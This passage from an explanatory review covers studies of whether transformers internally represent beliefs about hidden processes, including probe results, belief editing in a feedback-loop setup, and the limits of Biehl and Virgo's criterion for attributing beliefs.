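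This suggests that the models use these representations, though the researchers acknowledge that the part encoding the next prediction could explain the shift. They also selected processes that the models could predict well, and they warn that linear maps can find apparent structure where none exists. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a similar test in more realistic text, with an eight-state hidden variable. The model's internal activity contained a noisier version of the ideal beliefs. A noisy match would fail Biehl and Virgo's exact condition, so a version that tolerates approximation would be more useful for studying real networks.

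The transformer study closest to Biehl's circle, though not one he co-wrote, is *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), by Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues. They trained transformers on the joint output of two machines that respond to each other, and found that the networks represented beliefs about each machine separately, with an R² of at least 0.992. By editing one set of beliefs, they could change a network's predictions as if only its beliefs about that machine had changed, but this didn't work for every process they tried.

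Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that two machines in a feedback loop could have produced any joint sequence. As with Biehl and Virgo's criterion, the existence of such a description therefore reveals little. Their results do offer one reason to prefer some descriptions to others, which is that some require an observer to track fewer numbers. If one machine has three internal states, and the other has three internal states and two possible outputs, an observer needs 17 numbers to track their joint state but only 7 to track them separately. The "agents" in this work have no goals, and neither do the processes in the other transformer studies, so the experiments provide evidence about a system's beliefs but not about its goals.
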